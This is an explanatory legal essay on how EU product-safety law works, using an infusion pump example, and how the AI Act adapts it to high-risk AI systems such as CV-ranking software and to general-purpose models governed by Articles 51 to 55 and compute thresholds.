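# Regulating general-purpose AI as a product: how the legal framing works and what it misses

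## Product-safety law before AI: the concepts and how they work together

Product-safety law lets a company sell a product only if it meets set requirements, and lets public authorities take it off the market if it proves dangerous. In the European Union, a common template, the New Legislative Framework of 2008, shapes most of these rules for industrial goods, from toys and lifts to drones and medical devices. The EU's AI Act of 2024 draws substantially on the same template, according to *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework* (Graux, Garstka and colleagues, 2025). Lawyers, regulators and companies disagree about how well the template suits AI that can do many different tasks, and their arguments depend on concepts that lawmakers developed decades earlier for machines.

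An AI *model* is a very large set of numbers, adjusted during training, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. It does nothing until somebody runs it inside other software. An AI *system* is the model together with that software, which may include a chat window, standing instructions, filters and links to databases. One model can be used in a tutoring program, a customer-service line and a legal research tool at the same time. An *agent* is a system that plans and takes actions through tools, with little human involvement between steps. It might search the web, run code and choose its next action based on the results. A fault can therefore arise in the model, in the software around it, or in something the agent interacts with.

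### From detailed rules to essential requirements

Until the mid-1980s, European officials wrote technical law in great detail, product by product. The European Commission's handbook on product law, *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), attributes this to a lack of confidence in manufacturers' rigour on health and safety. In some fields, such as measuring instruments, public authorities certified products themselves. New rules also came slowly because, until 1986, every member state had to agree to them.

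In *Cassis de Dijon*, a 1979 case about a French liqueur, the European Court of Justice held that a country could keep out goods lawfully sold elsewhere in the Community only if they failed "essential requirements". Because failing a lesser requirement could not justify a ban, European law needed to contain only the essential ones.

The Council (1985), made up of ministers from the member states, drew that conclusion in a resolution of 7 May 1985 on a new approach to technical harmonisation. The New Approach has four principles. Legislation sets only the essential safety requirements. Standards bodies write the technical specifications that show how to meet them. Those specifications are voluntary. National authorities must presume that a product made to the standards meets the essential requirements. A manufacturer may ignore the standards, but must then prove by other means that its product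 is safe. Some 27 directives followed this pattern, compared with about 700 of the older kind, and the 27 opened whole industrial sectors to free trade.

The European Commission acknowledges that the technique suits only fields where lawmakers can separate essential requirements from technical specifications, where the products are similar enough to share those requirements, and where standards can address the hazards. Lifts easily meet these conditions, since they all carry people or goods up and down and most of their failures are familiar.

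Standards alone did not make national authorities trust one another's products, so in 1989 and 1990 the Council added common procedures for checking conformity. In 2008 the EU combined these rules in the New Legislative Framework. One half of it, Regulation 765/2008, governs the CE mark and the accreditation of testing bodies. It originally governed market surveillance too, which has had its own regulation since 2019. The other half, Decision 768/2008, is a set of model clauses that bind manufacturers only when lawmakers copy them into an act on a particular kind of product. This is why the rules for toys and for medical devices look alike but differ in places. The framework may change again. BEUC's *Towards the EU Product Act*, a checklist from the European consumer organisation, urges lawmakers to tighten the rules on market placement and surveillance in an upcoming European Product Act.

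### What the maker has to prove

Intended purpose comes first because nobody can decide what to test without it. It is the use for which the maker supplies the product, as described in the maker's instructions and product information, or the ordinary use that follows from the design. Under the 1985 resolution, safety already depended on intended purpose. Products could go on the market only if they endangered nobody when properly installed and maintained and used for their intended purposes.

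This gives the maker considerable control over the test its product must meet, and a maker might be tempted to describe the purpose narrowly. To counter this, the law also considers *reasonably foreseeable use*, meaning use that could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". A maker has to consider how the average user would see the product. If amateurs are likely to buy a tool meant for professionals, its design and instructions must allow for amateurs. Machinery law also requires makers to consider *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, which is use outside the intended purpose that can be predicted from ordinary human behaviour. But according to the European Commission, a manufacturer is not responsible when it makes a machine tool for trained workers and a rental firm hires it out to untrained consumers.

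Once the maker knows the uses, it lists the hazards and works out which essential requirements apply. An essential requirement sets a result, such as protection against electric shock, but leaves the method to the maker. A *harmonised standard* supplies a method. One of the three European standards organisations (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) writes it at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal cites the standard, a product that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, which is called the *presumption of conformity*. The maker still has to look for risks that the standard's drafters did not think of.

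Regulators can expect a great deal of detail in product-safety specifications. *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) gives the example of a specification that the Commission itself wrote for medical tests that detect HIV or the virus behind COVID-19. It sets the number of experiments, whether laypeople or experts should administer the test, the measurements to record and the thresholds for a pass, which leaves manufacturers very little to interpret.

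*Conformity assessment* is how the maker shows, before sale, that a product meets the requirements. Lawmakers choose among eight basic modules, lettered A to H, according to the product's risk and complexity. Under module A, which suits simple, low-risk goods, the maker does all the checks. Under module B, a *notified body* examines the design or a specimen, and a further module covers whether the units produced match it. A notified body is an independent testing or certification organisation that a member state has judged competent and formally designated. Under module G it verifies every unit, while under module H it assesses the maker's whole quality system instead. Whichever module applies, the maker alone is responsible for compliance. It signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the *CE mark*, which the European Commission calls a key indicator of compliance "(but not proof)".

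### When the duties begin, and when they begin again

All of this must be complete when the maker places the product on the market. *Placing on the market* means making a product available in the EU for the first time. The European Commission calls this the most decisive moment in the application of product law, because the product has to meet the rules in force on that day. Placing on the market requires a finished product and an offer or agreement to transfer ownership, possession or some other right in it. Neither payment nor physical delivery is necessary. Later transfers, such as from a wholesaler to a shop, are further acts of *making available*.

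The concept applies to each unit, not to the product type. A kettle sold the week after a new rule takes effect must meet different requirements from an identical kettle sold the week before.

*Putting into service* is the first use of a product in the EU, by its end user, for its intended purpose. When an employer provides a product for its staff, the product is put into service when they first use it. Many product laws don't use the concept. It matters most for products that a company builds and then uses itself. If a machine never leaves its maker's factory, the maker hasn't transferred it to anyone and so hasn't placed it on the market, and most product laws don't apply to it. The laws on machinery and measuring instruments do, because they also cover products made for the maker's own use.

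The duties fall mainly on the *manufacturer*, which is whoever makes the product, or has it made, and markets it under its own name or trademark. An importer or distributor that puts its own brand on the product, or alters it enough to affect compliance, legally becomes the manufacturer. A company that builds a machine from CE-marked parts is likewise responsible for the whole machine. It may rely on the assessments of those parts, but safe parts can still make an unsafe machine.

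A *substantial modification* after the sale turns a product into a new one in law, whereas repair and maintenance do not. A modification is substantial only if it meets three conditions: it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the initial risk assessment did not foresee; it changes the nature of the hazard or raises the risk; and somebody then makes the product available again, or puts it into service where the law covers that. The European Commission applies the same conditions to software updates. Whoever made the change must then put the product through a full conformity assessment, but need not repeat tests or write new documentation on aspects that the change leaves untouched. The original statement of purpose therefore also serves as the baseline against which the maker measures every change, even years later.

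Through *market surveillance*, national authorities check products that are already on sale. They concentrate on the riskier ones and judge them by their intended purpose and foreseeable use.

### An infusion pump from design to recall

Suppose a company designs an infusion pump, a software-controlled hospital machine that delivers a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. The EU's medical device regulation has its own version of several steps, but it follows the order of the general template.

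The company first writes down the pump's purpose, which is for trained nurses to give common drugs to adults on hospital wards. It must therefore test the flow rates that adults need, but not the tiny rates that would suit a premature baby. A tired nurse will sooner or later type 50 where the prescription reads 5.0, and the company must account for that mistake and cannot leave it to the nurse to prevent.

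For each hazard, the engineers estimate how severe the harm would be and how likely it is, then place the two estimates on a grid that shows which risks they have to reduce. Pouget and Zuhdi describe the order in which makers of medical devices and machinery reduce these risks. They start with the design, for example by having the software block any rate above a safe limit. Next they add protective measures, such as an alarm for air in the line, and finally they use warnings and manuals for the risks that remain. The software can go through the same process because programmers wrote it piece by piece. An engineer can check the routine that converts a dose into a motor speed on its own, and then check that it works with the rest.

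A fault in this pump could kill a patient, so a notified body examines the company's evidence. If the body is satisfied, the company signs the declaration, affixes the CE mark and files the technical documentation, which under the general rule it must keep for ten years. The company places the first pump on the market when it agrees to supply that finished unit to a hospital. If lawmakers tighten the rules a year later, the hospital may keep using that pump, but new pumps of the same model must meet the new rules.

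Two years later, the company releases a software update that stops the display from freezing, which counts as maintenance. Then it prepares a second update that lets the pump adjust the dose by itself based on the patient's blood pressure. The company did not foresee this function in its original risk assessment, and it creates a new hazard because a faulty sensor could now change the dose. The updated pump counts as a new product, so the company needs a new assessment before supplying it. It can reuse its old battery tests if it can show that the change does not affect them.

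Suppose a hospital discovers that one batch of pumps doubles the dose after running for several days. The company must correct, withdraw or recall the pumps and immediately inform the authorities in the countries where it sold them. If the company delays, a market surveillance authority can demand documents, test samples and order action. Normally the authority gives the company at least ten working days to reply. If the risk is serious, the authority can act first and hear the company afterwards, and it must have the pumps withdrawn or recalled unless another measure would remove the danger as effectively. It also alerts the other member states. The company can use serial numbers to limit the recall to the faulty batch, but if there is any doubt about which pumps have the fault, it must recall all of them.

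The 1985 resolution told authorities investigating an unsafe product to establish whether it had failed the essential requirements, whether its maker had misapplied a standard, or whether the standard itself was deficient. A deficient standard can lose its presumption of conformity, which affects every company that relied on it. Product liability, a separate branch of law, governs compensation for the patients.

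### Four assumptions

The pump is an easy case because it has four properties that the template presupposes, though the law allows some slack in each.

The pump is a *bounded object*, meaning that the company can draw a line around it and test what lies inside. Hospitals do connect pumps to other equipment. A maker that sells two products to work together must deal with the risks of the combination, but it knows which two products it is combining.

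The pump also has a *known use*. Foreseeable use and misuse extend beyond what the manual describes, but they still depend on that known use. An engineer can list the ways people might mishandle a pump because everybody agrees on what a pump is for.

The product has an *identifiable maker*, whose name and postal address are on the casing, and who understands the design and can repair it. Supply chains can involve many firms, so the rule on branding makes the firm whose name is on the product responsible for all of the work.

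Last, there is a *moment of release after which the object stays much the same*. The template does cover some of what happens after the first sale, since the 2008 reform gave enforcement after sale as much weight as the requirements before it. It also allows an update without a new assessment if the maker provided for it in the original risk assessment, or if it leaves the hazards no worse than before. But in both cases somebody has to know, before the update reaches the ward, what it will make the pump do.

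## 2021: the European Commission proposes to regulate AI as a product

On 21 April 2021 the European Commission, the institution that drafts EU laws, proposed to regulate some AI software in much the same way as lifts and infusion pumps. The provider of a "high-risk" system would have to meet a set of requirements, show that it had met them, affix the CE mark and answer to market surveillance authorities after the sale. The European Parliament and the Council negotiated the text for three years before it became the AI Act in 2024. They added a good deal, including rules on general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared, but kept the product-safety core.

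### Why the Commission chose product law

The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* to the proposal relies mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows measures for the establishment and functioning of the internal market. Some member states were already considering their own AI rules, and the Commission feared that requirements would differ from country to country and that neither providers nor users would know which rules applied to them. Another article, on personal data, supports only a few provisions, notably the limits on live facial recognition by police.

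Article 114 pointed towards a law about markets, but that law did not have to treat AI as a product. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, rests on the same article and regulates services. Existing institutions explain more of the Commission's choice to regulate AI as a product. By 2021 the New Legislative Framework covered more than 20 sectors, and manufacturers were already building AI into machines and medical devices that notified bodies examined. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) concluded that AI rules should fit into those examinations without disrupting them. National authorities already knew how to inspect products and order recalls. Standards bodies could write the technical detail and revise it as the technology changed.

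Officials also pictured AI as software built for a particular purpose. The impact assessment calls AI an "emerging general-purpose technology", by which it means a family of programming techniques with many applications, not a single program that can do many things. It uses a definition from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, under which an AI system makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of human-defined objectives. A footnote adds that most AI systems at the time were rule-based, meaning they followed rules their programmers had written. To estimate costs, the European Commission assumed that an average AI system cost about €170,000 to develop, the budget of a modest software project, and that compliance would add €6,000 to €7,000. Kaminski and Selbst (2025), in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, describe the mental model behind the law as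 AI that one actor develops and another uses for a particular purpose.

The Commission recognized that some AI would change after sale. Under its proposal, a provider could describe in advance how a system might change as it learned, and changes within this description would need no new assessment. The US Food and Drug Administration had suggested a similar idea for medical software in 2019.

The Commission compared this approach with several others. The effect of a voluntary label would have depended on how many companies applied for it. Separate laws for particular uses would have addressed each problem only after it appeared. Binding rules for all AI would have burdened many harmless applications for little gain in public trust. The Commission therefore proposed binding rules for high-risk systems and voluntary codes of conduct for the rest. In its public consultation, 42.5% of respondents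 supported limiting the requirements to high-risk uses, while 30.6% had doubts.

Trust mattered because the Commission wanted companies to use more AI. Article 1 of the adopted Act lists the "uptake" of trustworthy AI among its purposes, alongside protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. According to Kaminski and Selbst, this helps explain the choice of product law, because this kind of regulation tends to assume that a technology needs fixing so that people can use it.

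### Two routes to high-risk status

Article 6 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, makes a system high-risk in either of two ways. The first depends on Annex I, a list of EU product laws. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside body to assess the product. Suppose the maker of the infusion pump trained its dose-adjusting function on patient records. A notified body must already assess the pump, so the function would be high-risk, and the notified body would check the AI requirements together with the medical ones. The laws on cars, aircraft and trains are in a separate part of the annex. These laws are older and more detailed, so the AI requirements do not bind the makers directly, but officials must take those requirements into account when they write new rules under these laws.

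The other way is through Annex III, which is separate from existing product law. It lists uses of AI in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and elections. To draw up the original list, the European Commission screened a pool of possible uses, starting with 132 from a draft international standard. Its criteria included how severe the harm could be, how many people it could reach, whether they could opt out and whether the outcome could be reversed. The Commission can add uses within the eight areas without the full legislative process if they are as risky as those already listed.

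A provider can sometimes decide for itself that its system falls outside the Annex III category. Article 6 exempts a system that poses no significant risk because, for instance, it performs a narrow procedural task or does preparatory work for a human assessment. Systems that profile people never qualify. The provider documents its conclusion and, under the 2024 text, registers the system, but no authority checks the decision beforehand. In 2021 the Commission had rejected letting providers assess their own level of risk, arguing that this would leave them uncertain about their obligations and raise their costs. Kaminski and Selbst warn that the exemption encourages companies to add a human to the process, perhaps only for show, to escape the requirements.

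### A CV-ranking program under Articles 9 to 15

Recruitment software suits the Act fairly well, and the Commission used it in 2021 as an example of a high-risk system that is not part of a machine. Suppose a company trains a program on past job applications and the marks recruiters gave them, then sells it to read and rank applications for junior accounting jobs in Germany. A recruiter then decides whom to interview. Annex III covers recruitment, and the company cannot use the exemption because the program profiles applicants.

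The requirements are in Articles 9 to 15. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, but a provider can already see what they involve.

Article 9 requires the company to set up a risk management system. The company must list the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The obvious risk here is discrimination. The program might mark down applicants with gaps in employment, which would hurt mothers, or it might learn to use postcodes, which the European Commission cites as a proxy for ethnicity. The company must also consider foreseeable misuse, such as a recruiter never reading past the top ten names. It must then reduce each risk, and the risk of the system as a whole, to an acceptable level.

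Article 10 requires the company's training and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. The data must also suit the people the program will assess and the places where employers will use it. Kaminski and Selbst give the example of COMPAS, a program that estimates whether an offender will commit another crime. In 2016 Wisconsin's highest court noted that nobody had yet validated it on the state's population. A program trained on German applications for accounting jobs could fail in the same way in Portugal. The 2024 text also lets providers process sensitive data, such as race, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Without such data, the company might be unable to tell whether its program disadvantages a minority.

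Article 11 requires the company to write technical documentation that allows an authority to judge compliance, and Article 12 requires it to build in automatic logs. Article 13 requires instructions that tell the employer what the program is for, how accurate it is, where it is likely to fail and how it performs for particular groups. Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee. For example, the company might show the recruiter the reasons for each score and make the ranking easy to override. Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy", along with robustness and cybersecurity.

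The company then assesses its own compliance, without an outside body, and registers the program in an EU database. The employer has fewer duties. It must follow the instructions, assign oversight to competent staff, keep the logs for at least six months in most cases and tell applicants about the system. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), which Kaminski and Selbst quote, Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius found this division of labour strange. They wrote that under the draft, users "must simply follow the instruction manual" on human oversight. The duty to assign competent staff goes somewhat further than that, but the company still decides how much oversight the program needs.

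The company can do all this because it knows what task the program performs. It can run a few thousand old applications through the program, compare the error rates for men and women, and correct the data if the rates differ. If the program had no fixed task, the company would not know which applications to collect or what to count as an error.

Even here, a model's overall accuracy does not determine how it will treat a particular applicant. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that developers can usually build many models with similar overall accuracy that disagree about individual cases. The models make about the same number of mistakes, but about different people, so one might reject an applicant whom another would have put forward for interview. These disagreements result from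 ordinary choices, such as how to prepare the data, and from the fact that no model is perfect, rather than from carelessness.

Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that the Act already requires providers to report performance for specific persons as well as for whole datasets. They suggest that a provider retrain its model several times, measure how often the versions disagree about each person, and give the results to the deployer. A recruiter, for example, could then look more closely at the applications on which the versions disagree. The proposal is practical, but it depends on a reading of the accuracy rules that no court has tested.

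### Whether a violated right is a defect

The first major objection to the Act is that lawmakers applied rules for physical safety to violations of rights, which are a different kind of wrong. A medical pump that doubles the dose is defective because it does something its maker did not intend, but a CV-screening program can violate someone's rights while doing exactly what its maker intended.

According to Kaminski and Selbst, the Act treats AI systems like lifts or children's toys when it should treat them as bureaucratic systems for making decisions. Someone turned down by a public office can usually ask for reasons and appeal, but people don't have those rights against a product. Product law also tolerates some harm, since it requires makers to reduce risks to an acceptable level and relies on recalls when they fail. Under EU law, a violation of fundamental rights normally doesn't depend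 on a certain amount of measurable harm, so an employer that discriminates against one applicant can't defend itself by showing that it treated the other 99 fairly.

Almada and Petit (2025) make a more cautious version of the argument in *The EU AI Act*. They describe the Act as a hybrid of product safety and fundamental rights protection. They warn that because these two legal traditions are built differently, a law that joins them may not work unless it allows for the differences. In another version of the article, they compare the Act to a medley, which tries to combine the best of both repertoires and may deliver too little of either. They do not claim the combination must fail, and they suggest some adjustments to the text.

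In 2021, the Commission considered treating risks to safety and risks to rights separately. Under one alternative, only AI with safety implications would have gone through a product-style assessment. For AI that threatened rights, providers would have supplied documentation and information, while users such as employers would have had more extensive duties to manage the risks. The Commission rejected this because the risks depend in large part on how providers design a system. Users already had to respect equality and data protection law, it argued, but those laws left gaps in providers' duties.

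Product regulation suits some harms well. If a hiring program misjudges women because its training data contained few of them, the fault lies in the design, the employer probably cannot see it, and the provider can measure and repair it. That is close enough to a defect for product law to be useful. Product law is much less useful for deciding whether an employer should rank people by their predicted loyalty at all, or whether an applicant deserves a hearing, because better data would not settle those questions.

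### Complaints, courts and authorities

The 2021 proposal offered very little to the people AI systems are used to assess. The EU's data protection regulators called the absence of any reference to these people a "blind spot". The Commission had also considered and rejected requirements for "effective redress" and for a fundamental rights impact assessment, which it thought would duplicate the assessment that data protection law already required of many users.

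Lawmakers made some concessions in the adopted Act. Article 86 lets a person ask the deployer to explain certain decisions based on a high-risk system's output. Article 85 lets people complain to a market surveillance authority. Article 27 brought back the fundamental rights impact assessment, but only for public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that buys the CV program does not have to carry one out.

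The rejected applicant still cannot sue the provider under the Act. As Kaminski and Selbst explain, the authority handles a complaint as part of its normal work, and national law determines whether the applicant can take the authority to court. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), by contrast, people can sue both the company that processes their data and the regulator that mishandles their complaint. Through such cases, the EU's Court of Justice has developed the law on data rights. Fewer cases will probably reach it under the AI Act, though some may arrive by other routes. For instance, a court in Sofia referred questions about Article 86 in a consumer dispute over automatically generated phone bills.

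Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius call enforcement "a creature of product safety", but whether the inspectors will understand rights depends on the country. Kaminski and Selbst found that Finland planned to rely on ten existing market surveillance authorities, with its transport and communications agency as the contact point. Italy chose its cybersecurity agency, Luxembourg and Malta their data protection authorities, and Poland and Romania new bodies. National bodies that protect fundamental rights can also demand the documentation that providers keep under the Act. Applicants with the same complaint may therefore find very different expertise depending on where they live.

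### What other laws supply

Defenders of the Act reply that it never had to provide the rights itself. Eike Graef and Paul Nemitz (2024), whom Kaminski and Selbst cite for this view, argue that EU laws are "designed to complement and strengthen each other" and that critics should read them together. The Commission took the same position from the start. Its memorandum presents the proposal as a complement to the GDPR and anti-discrimination laws, which remain in force.

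These laws give the rejected applicant substantial rights. EU equality law prohibits employers from discriminating on grounds such as sex, ethnic origin, age or disability, whether or not they use software. The GDPR gives applicants access to their personal data and, with exceptions, protects them from significant decisions that a machine makes alone. The AI Act can make these rights easier to enforce. The European Commission observed in 2021 that violations are hard to detect and prove when a system is opaque. An equality body investigating the employer can now ask for test results and documentation that might otherwise not exist.

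But the applicant cannot ask for most of that material, because providers prepare it for authorities. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also gives the applicant limited help. It binds EU institutions, and member states when they implement EU law, so it affects a private employer mostly through equality and data protection laws. Those laws apply mainly to the employer rather than the provider. The Commission justified regulating providers by pointing to gaps in their duties under existing law, but only public authorities can enforce the duties that the Act adds to fill those gaps. The Commission left compensation to separate liability rules.

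Some applicants fall outside the other laws. One model may reject a person whom an equally accurate model would have accepted. Equality law offers no remedy if the disagreement has nothing to do with sex, age or another protected ground, and the GDPR's protection against fully automated decisions may not apply if a recruiter made the final decision. The AI Act's accuracy rules come closest to addressing this problem, but even on the reading that Frohnapfel and colleagues propose, the warning that the models disagreed would go to the employer.

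## 2022 to 2024: general-purpose models and the loss of a fixed intended purpose

The CV-ranking program can meet the AI Act's requirements because its provider knows what job it does. A large language model, which learns from a vast amount of text to predict what comes next, can be used for many jobs, and the company that trains it may not know which ones its customers will choose. OpenAI released GPT-3, an early model of this kind, in June 2020, ten months before the European Commission proposed the Act, but the proposal contained no rules for general-purpose AI. Over the next three years, lawmakers considered exempting general-purpose AI, then tried to apply the high-risk requirements to it, and then wrote a separate chapter for it.

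### Why the high-risk rules need a purpose

Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, trace the difficulty to the way the Act identifies risk. A system becomes high-risk under Annex III because of its intended purpose, which the provider declares. A company that trains a model for no particular purpose has no intended purpose to declare, so Annex III does not cover the model, however capable it is.

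The requirements on testing, accuracy and data also depend on purpose. A company can meet them if it chooses a purpose before it builds the system, but the developer of a general model builds first and its customers choose the purposes later. Boine and Rolnick conclude that such a developer could not comply even if it wanted to. They contrast it with a maker of geotextiles, the permeable fabrics that builders use to reinforce or drain soil. That maker can adapt to the European standard for fabrics used in roads or to the separate one for dams. A general model has far too many uses for its developer to do the same, and each use would need its own data and methods.

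The problem then passes to the customer. A school that used a general model to grade exams would be using it for a high-risk purpose. To comply, the school would need to know whether the training data represented its pupils, write technical documentation for a model it had not built, and probably train the model further. Boine and Rolnick thought that few schools or local authorities could manage this, and that some would ignore the law while others would avoid the models.

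They also argue that an AI system can be dangerous even when it isn't intended for a sensitive setting and its data are good. Lawyers filed briefs citing court cases that a chatbot had invented, although nobody had supplied the chatbot for use in court. In another case, researchers changed a drug-discovery model to favor toxic molecules instead of non-toxic ones and obtained 40,000 possible chemical weapons. The data were good, and the danger came from what the model could do.

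Product law can handle some general-purpose goods. A laptop has many uses, but its maker can address the hazards common to all of them, such as electric shock. Boine and Rolnick's argument is convincing against the high-risk requirements, which concern the effects of particular uses, but it does not exclude rules about dangers present in every use of a model.

### The Council tries the high-risk requirements

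In November 2021 the Council proposed to exempt general-purpose systems on the grounds that they had no intended purpose. Supplying one would not in itself trigger any duties. A company that put such a system to a high-risk use would legally become its provider and take on the duties itself, which left the school in the position Boine and Rolnick describe.

Six months later, under the French presidency, the Council reversed its position. If customers might use a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose, its developer would have to meet most of the high-risk requirements, including those on risk management, data and documentation. But the developer could avoid these requirements by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions. Since the list of those uses was short and specific, Boine and Rolnick expected developers to do so.

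The Council's final version, from November 2022, kept the principle that developers of general-purpose systems should have these duties, but the governments had not worked out how developers could perform them. The Commission would decide in a later legal act how the requirements should apply to these systems, after a consultation and an impact assessment.

Hacker and colleagues (2023) argue in *Regulating ChatGPT and Other Large Generative AI Models* that no developer could carry out the risk management the Council's text required. A developer would have to examine the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights in every high-risk use to which somebody might put the model. To check for bias in recruitment across ten occupations and 27 member states, it would need 270 sets of job applications, and recruitment is only one of many listed uses. Much of the work would concern uses that never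 happened, and only the largest companies could afford it. An honest developer could not rely on the exclusion either, because the Council required good faith and the developer of such a versatile model has every reason to expect that somebody will use it for a listed purpose.

Hacker and colleagues would therefore require risk management for concrete high-risk applications and mostly exempt the pre-trained model, except from non-discrimination rules, which they think may apply to developers. They would also extend the EU's content moderation rules for online platforms to these models.

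This avoids pointless testing, but it gives the hardest duties to customers that may know little about the model. The developer knows how it trained the model but not how customers will use it. Any workable law has to divide the duties between developers and customers and make developers share information.

### Parliament regulates the model itself

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, days after the Council settled its text. By January the chatbot had an estimated 100 million monthly users (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024, *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*). The European Parliament had not yet adopted its position, so it could still respond.

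The European Parliament's June 2023 text of the AI Act placed duties on the provider of any *foundation model*, meaning a model trained on broad data at scale, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. These duties applied regardless of what customers later did with the model. The provider would have to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, with help from independent experts, and document any that remained. It would also have to check its data for bias, save energy, run a quality management system, write instructions for companies building on the model, and register the model in an EU database. Providers of models that generate text, images or similar content would also have to guard against illegal output and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

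Parliament also wanted "appropriate levels" of performance, predictability and interpretability, among other qualities. Boine and Rolnick preferred this text to the earlier ones but thought the predictability requirement was unachievable. Developers cannot test every input in every context, and they do not understand in detail how a neural network turns an input into an output. It is also hard to judge what level is "appropriate" without knowing the model's purpose. A model might be predictable enough to suggest recipes but far from predictable enough to advise on drug doses.

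Parliament then had to agree on a text with the Council and the Commission. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct for foundation models instead of binding rules, arguing that the law should regulate applications of AI, not the underlying technology. Gstrein and colleagues count general-purpose AI among the most controversial subjects of the negotiations, which ended on 8 December 2023 after a 36-hour session. The agreed text kept binding duties for every general-purpose model but reserved the demanding ones for the most capable models. Parliament approved it in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46.

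They had also replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model". *Mapping Generative AI rules and liability scenarios in the AI Act* (Rodríguez de Las Heras Ballell, 2025) points out that the new term emphasises the variety of a model's uses rather than its role as a base for other systems. The 2021 proposal had left these models out because they lacked a single purpose, which was now the reason the law covered them.

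### What model providers owe under Articles 51 to 55

Article 3 of the 2024 Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other systems. *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (Braun, Vallery and colleagues, 2025) describes these models as a separate category with its own requirements. The rules have applied since 2 August 2025.

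Article 53 requires every provider of such a model to document how it trained and tested the model, and to give the authorities this documentation on request. The provider must give companies that build on the model documentation of what it can and cannot do, so that they can meet their own obligations. This helps the supplier of an exam-grading system, but it does not include the training data. The provider also needs a policy for complying with copyright law and must publish a summary of its training content. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from both documentation requirements unless the model poses systemic risk. Article 54 requires providers based outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it.

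Article 55 adds duties for models with *systemic risk*, which is large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. One example is making biological weapons easier to develop. The provider must evaluate the model, including by having testers try to make it behave dangerously. It must assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers that store it from attack.

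Under Article 51, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because such capabilities are hard to measure, the law presumes a model has them once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication).

Engineers often estimate this figure for a language model as

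training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the numbers that training adjusts and tokens are the words or word fragments the model reads. A model with 70 billion parameters that reads 15 trillion tokens uses about 6.3 × 10^24 operations and stays under the threshold. With 400 billion parameters and the same text, the total is 3.6 × 10^25, and the presumption applies. Later training meant to improve the model also counts.

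Article 52 gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission after its model crosses the threshold, or after learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria in Annex XIII such as test results, the number of users and the kinds of data the model handles. A provider therefore cannot avoid the obligations in Article 55 by stating a narrow purpose for its model.

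### What remains of product law

Much of this chapter resembles the rules for products such as infusion pumps. The duties fall on whoever places the model on the market. A provider that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, and until a standard exists it can rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance. The Commission can ultimately order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but an order cannot retrieve copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

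But the model needs no declared purpose, conformity assessment, notified body or CE mark. The Commission supervises providers through its AI Office, whereas national authorities supervise pump makers. The main difference is that Article 55 requires the provider to look for dangerous capabilities, whatever it says the model is for. A laptop maker has a similar duty to prevent electric shocks, but engineers understand how shocks happen, whereas they cannot list in advance everything a new model will be able to do.

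Intended purpose still decides whether a system built on the model is high-risk. *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that some providers of general-purpose systems were already excluding high-risk uses in their acceptable-use policies. This approach is close to the exemption in the Council's 2022 drafts. The Commission returned to the problem in May 2026.

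### Computing power as a substitute for purpose

The provider of an ordinary high-risk system can use the system's intended purpose to determine both whether the strict requirements apply and what to test. A computing threshold indicates only whether the strict requirements apply. A provider that knows its model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train still has to use the code of practice and its own judgement to decide whether to examine the model's knowledge of viruses or its skill at breaking into computers.

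The threshold has advantages as a way of deciding who has to do the testing. A company can estimate its computing before training starts and check the figure afterwards, and it cannot change the figure by rewriting its sales material. More computing has also generally produced more capable models, but the amount needed for a given capability keeps falling.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, writes that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Outside estimates of their training compute had usually been too high. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

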